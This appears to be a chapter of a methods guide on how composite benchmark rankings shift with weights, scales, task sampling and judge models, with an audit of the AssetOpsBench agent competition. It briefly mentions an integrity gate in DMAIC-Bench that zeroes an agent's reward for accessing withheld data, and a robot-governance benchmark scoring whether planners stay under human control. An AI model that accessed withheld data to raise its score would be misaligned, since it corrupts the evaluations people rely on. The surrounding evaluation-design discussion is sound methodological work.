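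In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) ran a random-weight test on version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged six tests: IFEval, BBH, MATH, GPQA, MuSR and MMLU-Pro. Their data covered 4,576 models.

They first asked how much separate information the six tests provide. Their measure, effective dimensionality, comes from breaking down the differences between models into independent axes. If λᵢ is the share of the variation that lies along axis i, then

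effective dimensionality = 1 / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

The measure would be 6 if six axes had equal shares of the variation, and 1 if a single axis had all of it. The leaderboard's value was 1.7, because one axis accounted for about three quarters of the variation. BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96.

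Which model ranks first depends on the weights, even though the tests are so similar. Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 sets of weights at α = 1, and the leader under equal weights lost first place in 38% of them. In total, 23 models came first at least once. The table also gives the spread of the weights, calculated from the formula above.

| Concentration α | Standard deviation of each weight (average 16.7%) | Draws with a different winner |
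|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29.5 points | 63% |
| 1 | 14.1 points | 38% |
| 5 | 6.7 points | 19% |
| 10 | 4.8 points | 12% |

How closely the tests agree across all models explains little about the top of the ranking. When Sha and Zhao sorted the models by overall score and examined 500 at a time, effective dimensionality fell to 1.40 among the upper-middle models but rose to 2.52 among the strongest. The leading models differ more in what they are good at than the models just below them do. The leader under equal weights ranked only 441st on MATH, so it was bound to lose ground whenever the draw gave that test a large weight.

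A change of winner may also matter little if the two models have nearly the same score. To tell harmless changes from costly ones, the designer can calculate for each draw how much a user with those weights would lose by picking the published leader:

loss = highest composite score − published leader's composite score

Balanced is best for a user of the invented table who assigns weights of 0.5 to progress, 0.3 to cost efficiency and 0.2 to recovery, but this user would lose only 0.017 by choosing Thorough. The second designer, who assigns 0.2 to progress, would lose 0.284 by choosing Thorough.

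### Why a high Kendall's tau can hide a new leader

Sha and Zhao also removed MMLU-Pro, the most redundant of the six tests, and averaged the other five. The old and new rankings agreed closely overall, with a Kendall's tau of 0.946, but some models moved a long way. The leader fell to fourth, a model based on Qwen2.5-72B took first place, and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places.

Tau counts every pair of models equally. If the top model falls to fourth, its order reverses in only three of the roughly 10.5 million pairs among 4,576 models, which lowers tau by less than 0.000001. The value of 0.946 reflects about 283,000 reversed pairs, nearly all of them further down the table.

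The same tau reflects fewer swaps on a short leaderboard. *BankerToolBench* compares nine models, which make 36 pairs, so swapping two adjacent models gives a tau of (35 − 1)/36, or 0.944. Anyone who reports tau should also report the number of systems and any changes in the first few places.

Removing MMLU-Pro also shows a limit of the redundancy measure. Removing it changed effective dimensionality by less than 0.02, and Sha and Zhao suggest that maintainers can retire one of two tests with a correlation above 0.9 "without information loss". That's about right for ranking thousands of models roughly, but not for naming the best one, since two tests can order almost every pair of models the same way and still order the leading few differently.

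### Whether random weights are too extreme

Random draws include weights nobody would choose. With six components and α = 1, the largest weight averages 41% and the smallest 2.8%. In 19% of draws, a single test gets more than half the weight. If a leading system loses first place only under such weights, that is not meaningful evidence against its lead.

The objection explains only some of the 38%, because the winner still changed in 12% of draws at a higher concentration, α = 10. Most weights then lie between about 12% and 21%, and few people could say why a general leaderboard should give a test 17% rather than 14%. Sha and Zhao call the top spot "a weighting convention", which is too strong for weights this close to equal, since the leader kept its place in 88% of draws.

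It is better to draw only weights that somebody would defend. This restriction matters a great deal in the invented comparison, where recovery again has a weight of 0.2 and every permitted weight on progress is equally likely.

| Permitted weights on progress | Thorough first | Balanced first | Frugal first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.8 | 33% | 12% | 55% |
| 0.4 to 0.8, so that progress counts at least as much as cost | 66% | 24% | 10% |
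| 0.5 to 0.7 | 81% | 19% | 0% |

Frugal wins most often in the first row and never in the last. The percentages describe the set of permitted weights, not the probability that a policy is best, so a designer who publishes them also has to publish the permitted range. Where experts have proposed weights, as the 21 panel members did, the designer can compute the ranking for each proposal instead of drawing weights at random.

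### Leaving out components

The next test removes one component at a time and divides each remaining weight by 1 minus the weight removed, so that the weights add up to 1 again. This is the same as giving each component a weight of zero in turn, and it shows whether the ranking depends on a single measurement. With the first designer's weights, removing cost efficiency leaves the order unchanged, but removing progress reverses it. With the second designer's weights, removing cost efficiency puts Thorough first.

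In *FinTrace*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this test on a benchmark of 800 financial queries that models answer by calling data tools. The composite is the plain average of nine metrics. Software computes three of them, such as how closely the model's choice of tools matches a reference solution. A language model scores the other six, including whether the final answer is factually correct. In the main results, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first of 13 models with 0.788, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 0.750 and GPT-5.4 with 0.737.

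Removing any one metric gave a tau of at least 0.974, which means at most one of the 78 pairs among the 13 models changed places. The researchers also split the weight equally between the software metrics and the judged metrics and, separately, replaced the mean with the median. Each change swapped only the models in eighth and ninth place.

These tests show only that Opus 4.6 keeps its lead under small changes to the formula. Removing one of nine equal metrics raises the weight of each of the others only from 11.1% to 12.5%. In the published scores, GPT-5.4 beats Opus on the correctness of the final answer, 3.00 to 2.65 on a five-point scale, while Opus has a higher average on the other eight metrics. GPT-5.4 would take first place if correctness had more than about 48% of the weight and the other metrics shared the rest equally. Plenty of people who use an agent for financial research would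 give correctness that much weight, and Opus isn't the best choice for them.

### Changing the scale and the rule

The designer should then repeat the ranking with other defensible scales and combining rules. With the first designer's weights, a weighted geometric mean multiplies the components after raising each to the power of its weight:

score = progress^0.6 × cost efficiency^0.2 × recovery^0.2

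Under the geometric mean, Balanced scores 0.693, Thorough 0.682 and Frugal 0.563. Thorough loses first place even though the weights are unchanged, because the geometric mean penalises its cost efficiency of 0.30 more heavily. With the second designer's weights, Frugal stays first under both rules.

The rule for undefined values belongs on the same list, since it reversed third and fourth place on CogArena. If each choice has only a few alternatives, the designer can run every combination instead of sampling at random, as in a sweep of 80 settings for the AssetOpsBench competition's formula.

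A test can also reveal that part of a formula is doing nothing. Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *DMAIC-Bench*, tested 13 agents on industrial data analysis, where a failed check should sometimes stop the agent from continuing. Each run's reward is

harmonic mean of four measures × (1 − misuse) × integrity gate

The four measures cover which methods the agent used, how accurate its numbers were and whether it took the right route. Misuse is a penalty for violating statistical assumptions, and the integrity gate sets the reward to zero if the agent accessed withheld data. The logs recorded no such access in any run, so the gate was always 1. Removing it would not change any score or the ranking, though it could still deter or catch a future agent that cheats.

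### Resampling tasks and weights together

So far, each test has treated the component scores as exact. A different set of tasks would have given somewhat different scores, and that can reverse a ranking even if everyone agrees on the weights. To separate the two sources of doubt, the designer can repeat the following steps several thousand times:

1. Draw as many tasks as the benchmark has, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
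2. Recompute every system's component metrics on the drawn tasks, using the same tasks for all systems.
3. Recompute any scale that depends on the data, such as min-max limits.
4. Draw a set of weights, compute the composite scores and record the ranking.

The designer runs the procedure three times: once with the published weights and resampled tasks, once with the published tasks and random weights, and once with both varying.

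In the invented comparison, Thorough leads Balanced by 0.028 under the first designer's weights. If the difference between their scores on a single task has a standard deviation of 0.20, the standard error of the lead on 50 tasks is 0.20/√50, or 0.028, which is as large as the lead. When weights are drawn around the first designer's, with k = 50 as before, the lead varies with a standard deviation of 0.025. These two sources of variation are independent, so their variances roughly add.

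| What varies | Balanced ahead, 50 tasks | Balanced ahead, 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 13% | 13% |
| Tasks only | 16% | 2% |
| Both | 23% | 16% |

With 50 tasks, task sampling and disagreement about the weights contribute about equally to the uncertainty in the ranking. Running 150 more tasks would nearly remove the uncertainty due to sampling, but Balanced would still come out ahead in 16% of the draws because more data can't settle the disagreement about the weights.

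Varying only the weights would make DeepSeek-V4-Pro's lead on StoreBench look completely secure, but the lead also depends on the choice of tasks. DeepSeek's average score is at least as high as Claude Opus 4.8's on every component, so no weights can put Opus ahead. However, Opus had the higher composite on four of the 11 tasks, and resampling the tasks, using their published averages, would put it first among the models in about 12% of draws.

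The order of Gemini and Sol is less certain, because it can change with either the weights or the sample of tasks. Gemini leads with the published weights, but resampling the tasks puts Sol ahead in roughly a quarter of draws. Gemini's lead was therefore already too small to trust before the extra weight on reliability reversed it.

Published tests tend to vary only the weights or only the scores. Sha and Zhao varied the weights and kept the scores fixed. *BankerToolBench* varied both, but in separate tests. Its grading model checks each piece of work against an average of 150 criteria. To measure how often the model makes mistakes, the researchers compared 1,356 of its decisions with those of bankers. They then simulated 500 leaderboards with extra mistakes at the same rates. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 took the first two places every time, and only the third to fifth places varied.

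That result offers limited reassurance because the simulation assumed that the grader's mistakes are independent. Independent mistakes nearly cancel out over 100 tasks and about 15,000 criteria per model. If the grader consistently favored one model's style of spreadsheet, its mistakes would add up instead, and the simulation does not account for this.

### Attributing the variation to its causes

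When a designer varies many choices at once, Sobol indices measure how much of the variation each one causes. They are named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. For an output Y, such as one system's lead over another, and a choice X, the first-order index is

S = var(E[Y | X]) / var(Y)

This is the correlation ratio that Paruolo and colleagues use for components, applied to a choice the designer made. A second measure, the total index, includes the effects that X has only in combination with other choices:

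total index = E[var(Y | all choices except X)] / var(Y)

To see the difference, suppose the weights are either the first or the second designer's and recovery is either unscaled or min-max scaled, with all four combinations equally likely.

| Weights | Recovery | Thorough's lead over Frugal | Thorough's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6/0.2/0.2 | Unscaled | 0.116 | 1 |
| 0.6/0.2/0.2 | Min-max scaled | −0.080 | 3 |
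| 0.2/0.6/0.2 | Unscaled | −0.284 | 3 |
| 0.2/0.6/0.2 | Min-max scaled | −0.480 | 3 |

The weights have a first-order index of 0.81 for Thorough's lead, and the scale has an index of 0.19. The two add up to 1 because scaling recovery lowers the lead by 0.196 under either set of weights.

The result is different for the rank. Thorough's average rank is 2 with the first weights and 3 with the second, and likewise 2 with one scale and 3 with the other, so each choice has a first-order index of one third. The remaining third of the variance comes from the combination of the two choices, because Thorough is first only if both favor it. Each choice therefore has a total index of two thirds. A designer who tested the weights only with min-max scaling would find Thorough third every time and conclude that the weights don't affect its rank.

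With more choices, the designer estimates the indices from a few thousand simulated rankings. This takes little compute, since the benchmark's runs already exist and only the scoring changes. But the indices depend on which alternatives the designer allows. Adding a third set of weights that nobody would use could raise the share of variation due to weights without adding any information about the systems. The indices are most useful for deciding what to work on next. If most of the variation comes from the tasks, the benchmark needs more tasks. If it comes from the weights, the designer may do better to publish a separate ranking for each kind of user.

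### Choices outside the formula

Some choices affect the component scores before any formula combines them, and they can move a ranking more than the weights do.

The choice of judge can also change the ranking. When Cao and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, Claude Opus 4.6 stayed first, but GPT-5.4 overtook Claude Sonnet 4.6 for second place. Tau was 0.949, lower than for any of their changes to the formula. The new judge also widened GPT-5.4's lead over Opus on correct answers to 2.60 against 1.93. As a result, GPT-5.4 takes first place once correctness has a weight of about 28%, down from about 48%. Testing the judge and the weights separately would miss this effect, which is a good reason to vary choices together.

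StoreBench's comparison with people depends on which attempts are counted. Each human score comes from one selected attempt at a task, and the researchers had replaced three earlier attempts, two with coached retries and one after a platform fault. Counting the earliest completed attempts instead lowers the human average from 0.708 to 0.656, below both DeepSeek-V4-Pro (0.700) and Claude Opus 4.8 (0.668). Raising the weight on business has a smaller effect and could at most drop people to just behind DeepSeek.

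Changing the instructions given to agents can also change the ranking. Peng and colleagues ran DMAIC-Bench twice with the same scoring formula, once with ordinary instructions and once with explicit permission to stop. The top two agents kept their places, but 14 of the 78 pairs of agents reversed order, for a tau of about 0.64. Claude Fable 5.1 rose from ninth to third because it stopped correctly in 44% of the cases that called for stopping, up from 17%.

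### What makes a ranking stable

A system's lead is most secure when it outscores its closest rivals on every part of the benchmark. In *BankerToolBench*, GPT-5.4 led GPT-5.2 by only about two points overall but scored higher in every category of work, so changing the mix of work couldn't put GPT-5.2 ahead.

Changing the weights is more likely to put a system ahead of the leader if the two have different strengths, although a large overall gap can prevent this. Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than GPT-5.4 on client and marketing materials, 60.3 to 58.8, but much lower on valuation and financial modelling. Client and marketing materials make up 27% of the tasks, and they would have to make up about 83% before Opus took the lead, assuming the other categories kept their relative proportions. That share is far from the benchmark's survey-based mix of junior bankers' work, but a team that produces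 only pitch materials would have reason to try Opus first.

Changing the criterion weights in the same benchmark moved no model by more than one place. Bankers had assigned each criterion 1, 3, 5 or 10 points by importance. The researchers tried equal points, a flatter scale of 1, 2, 4 and 6, and a much steeper one of 1, 9, 25 and 100. They also tripled the weight of each of six categories of criteria in turn, which at most swapped Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which were 0.4 points apart in third and fourth place.

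A change in weights is also more likely to change the leader when there are many close competitors. The Open LLM Leaderboard had thousands of entries, so even a small change was likely to move one of them ahead of the leader. StoreBench compared only seven models, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro would come first in all of Sha and Zhao's kinds of random draw because it dominates the other six. If hundreds of variants of those models entered, some would probably trade a little reliability for profit or the reverse, and the leader's position would start to depend on the weights.

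## A worked audit of a published ranking: the AssetOpsBench competition

In the AssetOpsBench competition of 2025, the top two of 11 ranked teams finished 0.227 points apart on a 100-point scale, and the teams in third and fourth place finished 0.001 apart. The organisers later published every team's score on both tracks, along with a retrospective in which they identify a mistake in their formula. The published scores are enough to apply most of the tests from the previous section by hand.

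### The contest and its formula

The competition was part of CODS, a data science conference in India, and used AssetOpsBench, a benchmark for AI agents that help run industrial equipment. Patel, Zhou and colleagues (2025) worked with reliability engineers for 18 months to write its 141 requests, which draw on data from four chillers and two air-handling units. In one request, the agent has to identify which failures of a chiller the chiller's own temperature sensors could detect.

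In the planning track, teams rewrote the prompt that breaks a request into steps and assigns each step to a specialised agent, such as one that reads sensor data or one that searches maintenance records. In the execution track, the planner stayed fixed and teams changed the code that carries out the plan. Every entry had to use the model Llama 3 70B.

The organisers tested entries on 11 public scenarios and 11 hidden ones, and a language model judged whether the entry had completed each task. Teams never saw the questions in either set. "Public" means only that the leaderboard displayed the score during the contest. The score for each track was

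track score = 0.6 × public + 0.3 × hidden + 0.1 × semantic match

and the final score was

final score = 0.4 × planning + 0.6 × execution

The contest website announced a weighted average of the public and hidden phases but did not give the weights. It described the match score only as a "semantic measure".

| Rank | Team | Planning | Execution | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smart Maintenance Crew | 56.528 | 57.318 | 57.002 |
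| 2 | WaterLevel | 60.049 | 54.593 | 56.775 |
| 3 | LostSouls | 51.857 | 51.869 | 51.864 |
| 4 | BlueCube | 60.049 | 46.406 | 51.863 |
| 5 | Scalar_nitk | 49.141 | 51.863 | 50.774 |
| 6 | Entropians | 54.580 | 46.408 | 49.677 |
| 7 | Infinity | 49.137 | 49.139 | 49.138 |
| 8 | aviation_agent | 54.598 | 43.682 | 48.048 |
| 9 | horizon | 32.768 | 57.323 | 47.501 |
| 10 | kinatic | 43.680 | 40.956 | 42.046 |
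| 11 | EXL Health AI Lab | 32.767 | 43.680 | 39.315 |

The final score in each row of this table averages the scores of a team's planning entry and execution entry, which could come from different members. No scored run used a team's own planner together with its own execution code, so a row doesn't describe a single policy.

### A component on the wrong scale

The public and hidden scores ran from 0 to 100, but the match score ran from 0 to 1. The match score had a nominal weight of 10% but never added more than about 0.05 points to a track score. WaterLevel's planning score, for example, was 0.6 × 72.73 + 0.3 × 54.55 = 60.00 without the match score and 60.05 with it. This scaling mistake had the same effect as cutting the match score's weight to 0.1%.

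Multiplying the match scores by 100 puts WaterLevel in first place, ahead of Smart Maintenance Crew by between 0.05 and 0.6 points. The published figures have too few decimals to calculate the margin more precisely. The correction matters only because the two teams were so close. Match scores ranged from about 0.35 to 0.5, so even on the right scale they would have separated two teams by less than 2 points per track, while a single hidden scenario was worth 2.7 points.

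The match term probably decided third place, although the organisers call it almost inert. Each hidden scenario adds 2.73 points to a track score, and each public one adds twice that. In units of 2.73 points, LostSouls has 19 in both tracks. BlueCube has 22 in planning and 17 in execution, and 0.4 × 22 + 0.6 × 17 is also 19. The two teams therefore tied exactly on the weighted score for completed scenarios, and the gap of 0.001 comes from the match term and perhaps partly from rounding. ACM IKDD's *CODS 2025 Agentic AI Challenge* (2025) advertised ₹50,000 for the winner and ₹25,000 for each of two runners-up, so the gap decided which team received ₹25,000 if the prizes followed this table.

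### A score that doesn't fit the grid

The same step size also provides a check on the rest of the table. Of the 22 track scores, all except the winner's planning score equal a whole number of steps plus a match term of about 0.05 or less.

Smart Maintenance Crew's planning entry had a public score of 71.43%, which isn't possible on 11 pass-or-fail scenarios. Seven passes give 63.64% and eight give 72.73%. Five passes out of seven would give 71.43%, so four scenarios may have returned no result and been left out of the average.

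This matters more than the scale error. With eight passes out of 11, the team's lead over WaterLevel would grow from 0.23 to 0.54 points, but with seven the team would trail by 1.64. If it passed five and the other four counted as failures, its final score would drop to 50.77, about level with Scalar_nitk and six points behind WaterLevel. Anyone auditing the result should check this entry's log before testing any weights.

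### How little the weights have to move

Taking the published scores as they are, Smart Maintenance Crew trails WaterLevel by 3.521 points in planning and leads by 2.725 in execution. The break-even weight on execution is

3.521 / (3.521 + 2.725) = 0.564

Below that, WaterLevel wins. With the tracks weighted equally, it would have taken first place by 57.32 to 56.92. LostSouls and BlueCube swap places at an execution weight of 0.5999, just below the official 0.6.

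An even smaller shift in weight from public to hidden scenarios would change the winner. WaterLevel completed six of the 11 hidden scenarios in each track and Smart Maintenance Crew completed five, so Smart Maintenance Crew's lead depends entirely on public scores. If the two sets keep their combined weight of 0.9, WaterLevel takes first place once the public share falls from 0.6 to below 0.584.

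The margin is also small compared with the effect of completing one more scenario. The table shows how many points that adds to the final score.

| Type of scenario | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Hidden | 1.1 | 1.6 |

All of these exceed the winning margin of 0.227, so WaterLevel would have won with one more pass anywhere. The judge's verdict on a single borderline answer could have changed the winner. *AssetOpsBench-Live* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which describes the competition platform, lists the subjectivity of the judge's ratings, particularly those for hallucination, as a problem for future work.

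### Public scores that stopped at 72.73%

Four teams tied for the highest public planning score, 72.73%, or eight of 11 scenarios. Scoring on so few scenarios can produce ties at any level, but here there was also a ceiling. Three public scenarios asked agents to retrieve, summarise or bundle maintenance records. In more than 240 runs of each, two of these scenarios had no successes and the third had about two. An entry that completed the other eight therefore scored 72.73%.

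Better planning prompts couldn't raise that score. One entry, whose code the organisers checked, made only cosmetic changes to the starter template and reached 72.73%. Another entry, with a prompt about 12 times as long, reached the same score. On the hidden scenarios, the entry with the longer prompt scored 63.64%, the highest hidden score the organisers list.

The hidden set had a similar limit. No run completed any of its three maintenance-record scenarios, or a fourth about which types of time series analysis the system supports, so no run could score above seven of 11, or 63.64%. The fourth scenario looks odd because all 35 runs scored zero on every measure, including clarity and hallucination. The organisers conclude that the system declined to act, but a fault in the scenario or its grading could produce the same zeros. Removing the scenario would not change the order of hidden scores,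 since every run failed it.

Teams could submit up to 50 times and keep their best public result, so they could raise their score by luck. Suppose an entry has an 80% chance of completing each of the eight feasible public scenarios and no chance on the other three. Its average score is 58%, but in about 17% of attempts it completes all eight and scores 72.73%. A team that submitted it ten times would have an 84% chance of getting that higher score at least once, assuming independent runs. Teams could not retry the hidden scenarios this way, which is a good reason to give them more than half the weight of the public ones. Public scores should still keep some weight because 11 hidden scenarios are too few to rank teams reliably by themselves.

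Public and hidden scores correlated at 0.69 in planning but −0.13 in execution. The winner's execution entry fell from 72.73% on the public set to 45.45% on the hidden one, while BlueCube's rose from 45.45% to 63.64%. BlueCube's entry passed a task to a second agent when the first one failed, and the organisers suggest that this helped on the hidden questions.

They go further and call public execution scores essentially uninformative about hidden performance, but 11 teams are too few to establish that. The 95% interval around the correlation of −0.13 runs from roughly −0.7 to 0.5, so a moderate positive relationship is still possible. Still, the contest provides no evidence that a high public execution score carries over to new questions, even though that score makes up 36% of the final formula, more than any other component.

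### Eighty other formulas

The organisers also tested their formula by recomputing the ranking under 80 settings. They varied the execution weight from 0 to 1 and multiplied the match score by factors from 1 to 100. The official winner stayed first in 44% of the settings. The mean Kendall's tau with the official ranking was 0.61, so on average about 11 of the 55 pairs of teams switched order.

Those figures depend heavily on the range of the sweep. The table below uses the published track scores, with the match term unchanged and every execution weight in the range treated as equally likely.

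| Range of execution weights | Official winner first | Mean Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 44% | 0.75 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 59% | 0.87 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 68% | 0.93 |
| 0.6 to 0.99 | 100% | Not calculated |

A critic could choose the top row and a defender the bottom row, both using the same scores. The full range includes formulas that ignore one of the tracks, which would make little sense for a contest with two tracks. The range from 0.5 to 0.7 is easier to defend, and the winner still loses first place in about a third of that range.

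The winner keeps first place for execution weights from 0.564 to almost 1. This range is wide, although the organisers describe the winner as stable only in a narrow band around the official formula. The winner's position is fragile because the official weight of 0.6 is close to the lower end of the range. The organisers also found that the match scale affected the ranking more than the execution weight did, but that doesn't hold for first place. Multiplying the match score by 100 moves the break-even execution weight only from 0.564 to between about 0.6 and 0.7, though this is enough to take it past the official weight.

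### What the ranking supports

In 32 of the 55 pairs of teams, one team dominates the other on the two track scores, so their order doesn't depend on how the tracks are weighted. WaterLevel dominates eight of the other ten teams, and Smart Maintenance Crew dominates seven. One of these two teams comes first at every execution weight up to 0.9998. Above that, the team horizon leads by a few thousandths of a point. The scores are therefore reasonable evidence that WaterLevel and Smart Maintenance Crew had the strongest pairs of entries for this set of scenarios.

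The scores aren't strong evidence that the same two teams would lead on another set of scenarios. Even if two teams get different results on an average of only one scenario in 11, the standard error of the gap between their final scores is about 4.4 points, assuming the scenarios are a random sample of possible tasks. WaterLevel's lead over LostSouls is 4.9 points, and the six teams from third to eighth place are all within 3.9 points of each other.

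*How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) examined methods for replacing a large benchmark with a small selection of its questions. With as few as 10 questions, no method could consistently rank models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, and telling similar models apart often took as many as 250. Agent scenarios are longer than exam questions and may each provide more information, but 22 of them are unlikely to separate systems 0.2 points apart.

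The ranking can't show which language model to use, because all teams had the same one. It is also weak evidence of how the entries would perform on other kinds of equipment. The hidden questions, like the public ones, were about chillers, although the organizers had announced on the website that the hidden phase would use new datasets and different types of machine. Many hidden questions were also close variants of public ones. For example, a public question asked for the events recorded for one machine in June 2020, and its hidden counterpart asked for those in the first week of that month.

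## Reporting a ranking so that readers can judge it

A good report lets readers recompute the ranking, change the choices they disagree with and see which places stay the same. The AssetOpsBench organisers published every team's scores on both tracks, so outsiders can audit the ranking, but nobody can explain the winner's impossible planning score without the log of that run.

### What to publish

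Readers need the raw component values in their original units, because they can't recover them from a composite score. They also need the scaling constants, such as the $10 budget in the invented comparison, and the date of any price list. Each weight should come with its source and the reason for it, because readers can't tell from the formula whether a weight came from a customer survey or was picked because it looked about right, and the two deserve different amounts of trust.

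For a conditional metric, the report should give the number of cases as well as the rate. In *EmbodiedGovBench*, two of the four systems scored a perfect 1.000 for the integrity of human overrides, although neither detected a single override request. Readers can learn little from that score without the detection rate.

Readers also need to know the test setup. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, complains that developers publish coding results with very little information about prompts, tools or sampling, which makes scores hard to compare. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* describes two outlets that contradict each other on the models' costs, and points out that cost per task depends on thinking effort, caching and the software around the model.

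A report can include uncertainty, break-even weights for pairs of systems with close scores, and a range of ranks for each system in only a few more lines. Readers who know roughly how much weight they would give each benchmark can use the break-even weight to see which system in a pair ranks higher for them, without recalculating the composite scores.

The last item is a dated log of changes. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) compared release-day snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement. The score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a cybersecurity test had risen from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI said the higher figure came from a reasoning level customers can't buy and that it was looking into changing the figure back. Corrections like this are normal, but without a log, two readers can accurately quote different figures from the same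 page.

Stating an index's version number keeps readers from mistaking an old ranking for the current one. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that comparisons of the two models still cited a 66 to 61 win for Fable from an outdated version of the Artificial Analysis index, when the current version had them tied at 53.

### A report on the three policies

Suppose the first designer ran each of the invented policies ten times on 50 tasks, which makes 500 runs per policy. The results could look like this:

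| | Thorough | Balanced | Frugal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task progress | 80% | 65% | 40% |
| Cost per task | $7.00 | $4.00 | $1.00 |
| Runs with an error | 100 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 300 of 500 |
| Recovered runs, among those with an error | 96 of 100 | 194 of 200 | 294 of 300 |
| Composite score | 0.732 | 0.704 | 0.616 |
| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Range of ranks | 1–2 | 1–2 | 3 |

A second table explains how the designer got from the measurements to the ranking.

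| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scales | Progress and recovery from 0 to 1; cost efficiency = 1 − cost/$10, at prices on 1 March |
| Undefined values | Recovery leaves out runs without an error |
| Rule | Weighted arithmetic mean |
| Weights | Progress 0.6 and cost efficiency 0.2, because a finished task saves the team about $30; recovery 0.2, a judgement with no data behind it |
| Weights fixed | 2 March, a week before the first run |
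| Uncertainty | Thorough leads Balanced by 0.028 (95% interval −0.027 to 0.083) |
| Break-even weights on progress, with recovery at 0.2 | Balanced passes Thorough below 0.538; Frugal passes Thorough below 0.484 |
| Choices behind the range of ranks | Weight on progress from 0.5 to 0.7; arithmetic or geometric mean |
| Changes | Version 1.0, none |

The uncertainty estimate uses the earlier assumption that the difference between two policies' scores on a single task has a standard deviation of 0.20. The range of ranks reflects only the effect of the designer's choices, so the report has to give the sampling error separately.

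From these tables, the evaluator can write, "For a team that values a finished task at about $30, Thorough scored highest, but its lead over Balanced is within the margin of error and disappears if progress gets less than 54% of the weight." It would be wrong to write "Thorough is the best of the three agents," because that leaves out whose priorities the weights represent and treats a lead of one standard error as settled. "Thorough and Balanced are equally good" would also be wrong, because an interval that includes zero doesn't show that the true difference is zero.

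### Fixing the weights before seeing the results

The date in the second table matters because someone who had already seen the results could choose weights that make their preferred policy win. With recovery weighted at 0.2, Thorough wins if progress is weighted at 0.6, Balanced wins at 0.5 and Frugal wins at 0.4. All three weightings are easy to defend, so that person could write a sensible justification for whichever one they chose.

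A simple model shows how much this freedom is worth. Suppose two systems are equally good, and chance alone decides which is ahead on each component, independently of the others. With weights fixed in advance, the vendor of one system comes out ahead half the time. A vendor who can choose any weights afterwards loses only if the system is behind on every component, so with n components the chance of a win is

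1 − (1/2)ⁿ

If the weights can be chosen freely, the chance of a win is 75% with two components, 87.5% with three and 99.8% with nine. With two equally noisy, normally distributed components, requiring the weights to stay between 0.4 and 0.6 lowers the chance from 75% to about 56%.

The designer should settle the scales, the rule for combining scores, how to treat undefined values and the grounds for excluding a run, as well as the weights, and then test the formula on old results or on invented policies such as Idle. Such a test would probably have exposed the mis-scaled match score in the AssetOpsBench formula.

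Sometimes a designer finds a real fault only after seeing the results. The designer can then keep the planned score as the official one, publish the corrected score next to it with an explanation, and switch at the next edition. Designers should also publish both scores when they make a planned change to the weights. The Environmental Performance Index weighted its two main objectives 50–50 in 2010 and 30–70 in 2012, as Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013) note in *Fallacies of rankings and ratings*. Scoring one year's data with both sets of weights lets readers distinguish countries that improved from countries that gained from the new formula.

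Weights chosen before testing can still be biased. A sponsor that knows its product is cheap and mediocre can put half the weight on cost before anyone runs a test. Setting the weights early only prevents anyone from tailoring them to the results, so readers still need the reason for each weight.

### Three weight profiles in EmbodiedGovBench

An evaluator who can't justify a single set of weights can report the ranking under several. *EmbodiedGovBench* scores whether a robot stays under control, in four parts: using only permitted capabilities, recovering from failures, handling software upgrades safely and remaining accountable to people. The composite has 22 weights, four for the parts and 18 for the metrics inside them, and the researchers acknowledge that they haven't calibrated any against data. They weight the four parts equally by default, and recommend that evaluators report the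 ranking under at least three weight profiles and flag every reversal.

They tried this on four planners in 125 simulated household scenarios. Only one of the planners has a filter that checks permissions and logs decisions.

| Planner | Permissions | Recovery | Upgrades | Accountability | Composite | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a governance filter | 0.972 | 0.997 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.944 | 69.6% |
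| Modelled on SayCan | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.520 | 0.504 | 0.723 | 89.6% |
| Modelled on Code-as-Policies | 0.641 | 1.000 | 0.333 | 0.568 | 0.636 | 88.0% |
| Task success only | 0.593 | 0.998 | 0.325 | 0.392 | 0.577 | 89.6% |

The ranking was the same under all three profiles, and the researchers conclude that it is structurally robust. The component scores made that result almost inevitable. The filtered planner is behind only on recovery, by at most 0.003, so it can't lose first place unless recovery has more than 97% of the weight. The second and third planners would swap if accountability had more than about 68% and the other components split the rest equally.

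The choice of weight profiles also made the test easy to pass. The proposal lists equal, capability-heavy and accountability-heavy profiles, but the experiment replaces the third with a recovery-heavy one. All four planners score almost exactly 1 on recovery, so adding weight there narrows every gap between them without changing their order. The profiles also vary only the four top-level weights, not the 18 inner ones.

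The composite omits task completion, where a buyer would first notice the trade-off. The filtered planner completes 20 percentage points fewer tasks than the SayCan-style planner. In a weighted average of the composite and task completion, the SayCan-style planner would rank first if completion had more than about 52% of the weight. Readers can work this out because the researchers report completion separately.

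Three profiles take little computation and are easy to read, so the proposal is worth adopting as long as the profiles shift weight between components on which the systems really differ. Calculating the break-even weights first shows which components those are.

### Rank intervals for 152 countries

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre audits country indices at the request of their developers, and its audits can report an interval for each rank. In *JRC Statistical Audit of Commitment to Reducing Inequality Index*, Saisana and d'Hombres examined the 2017 edition of an index by Oxfam and Development Finance International. The index scores 152 countries on public spending, tax and labour policy, with equal weight for each.

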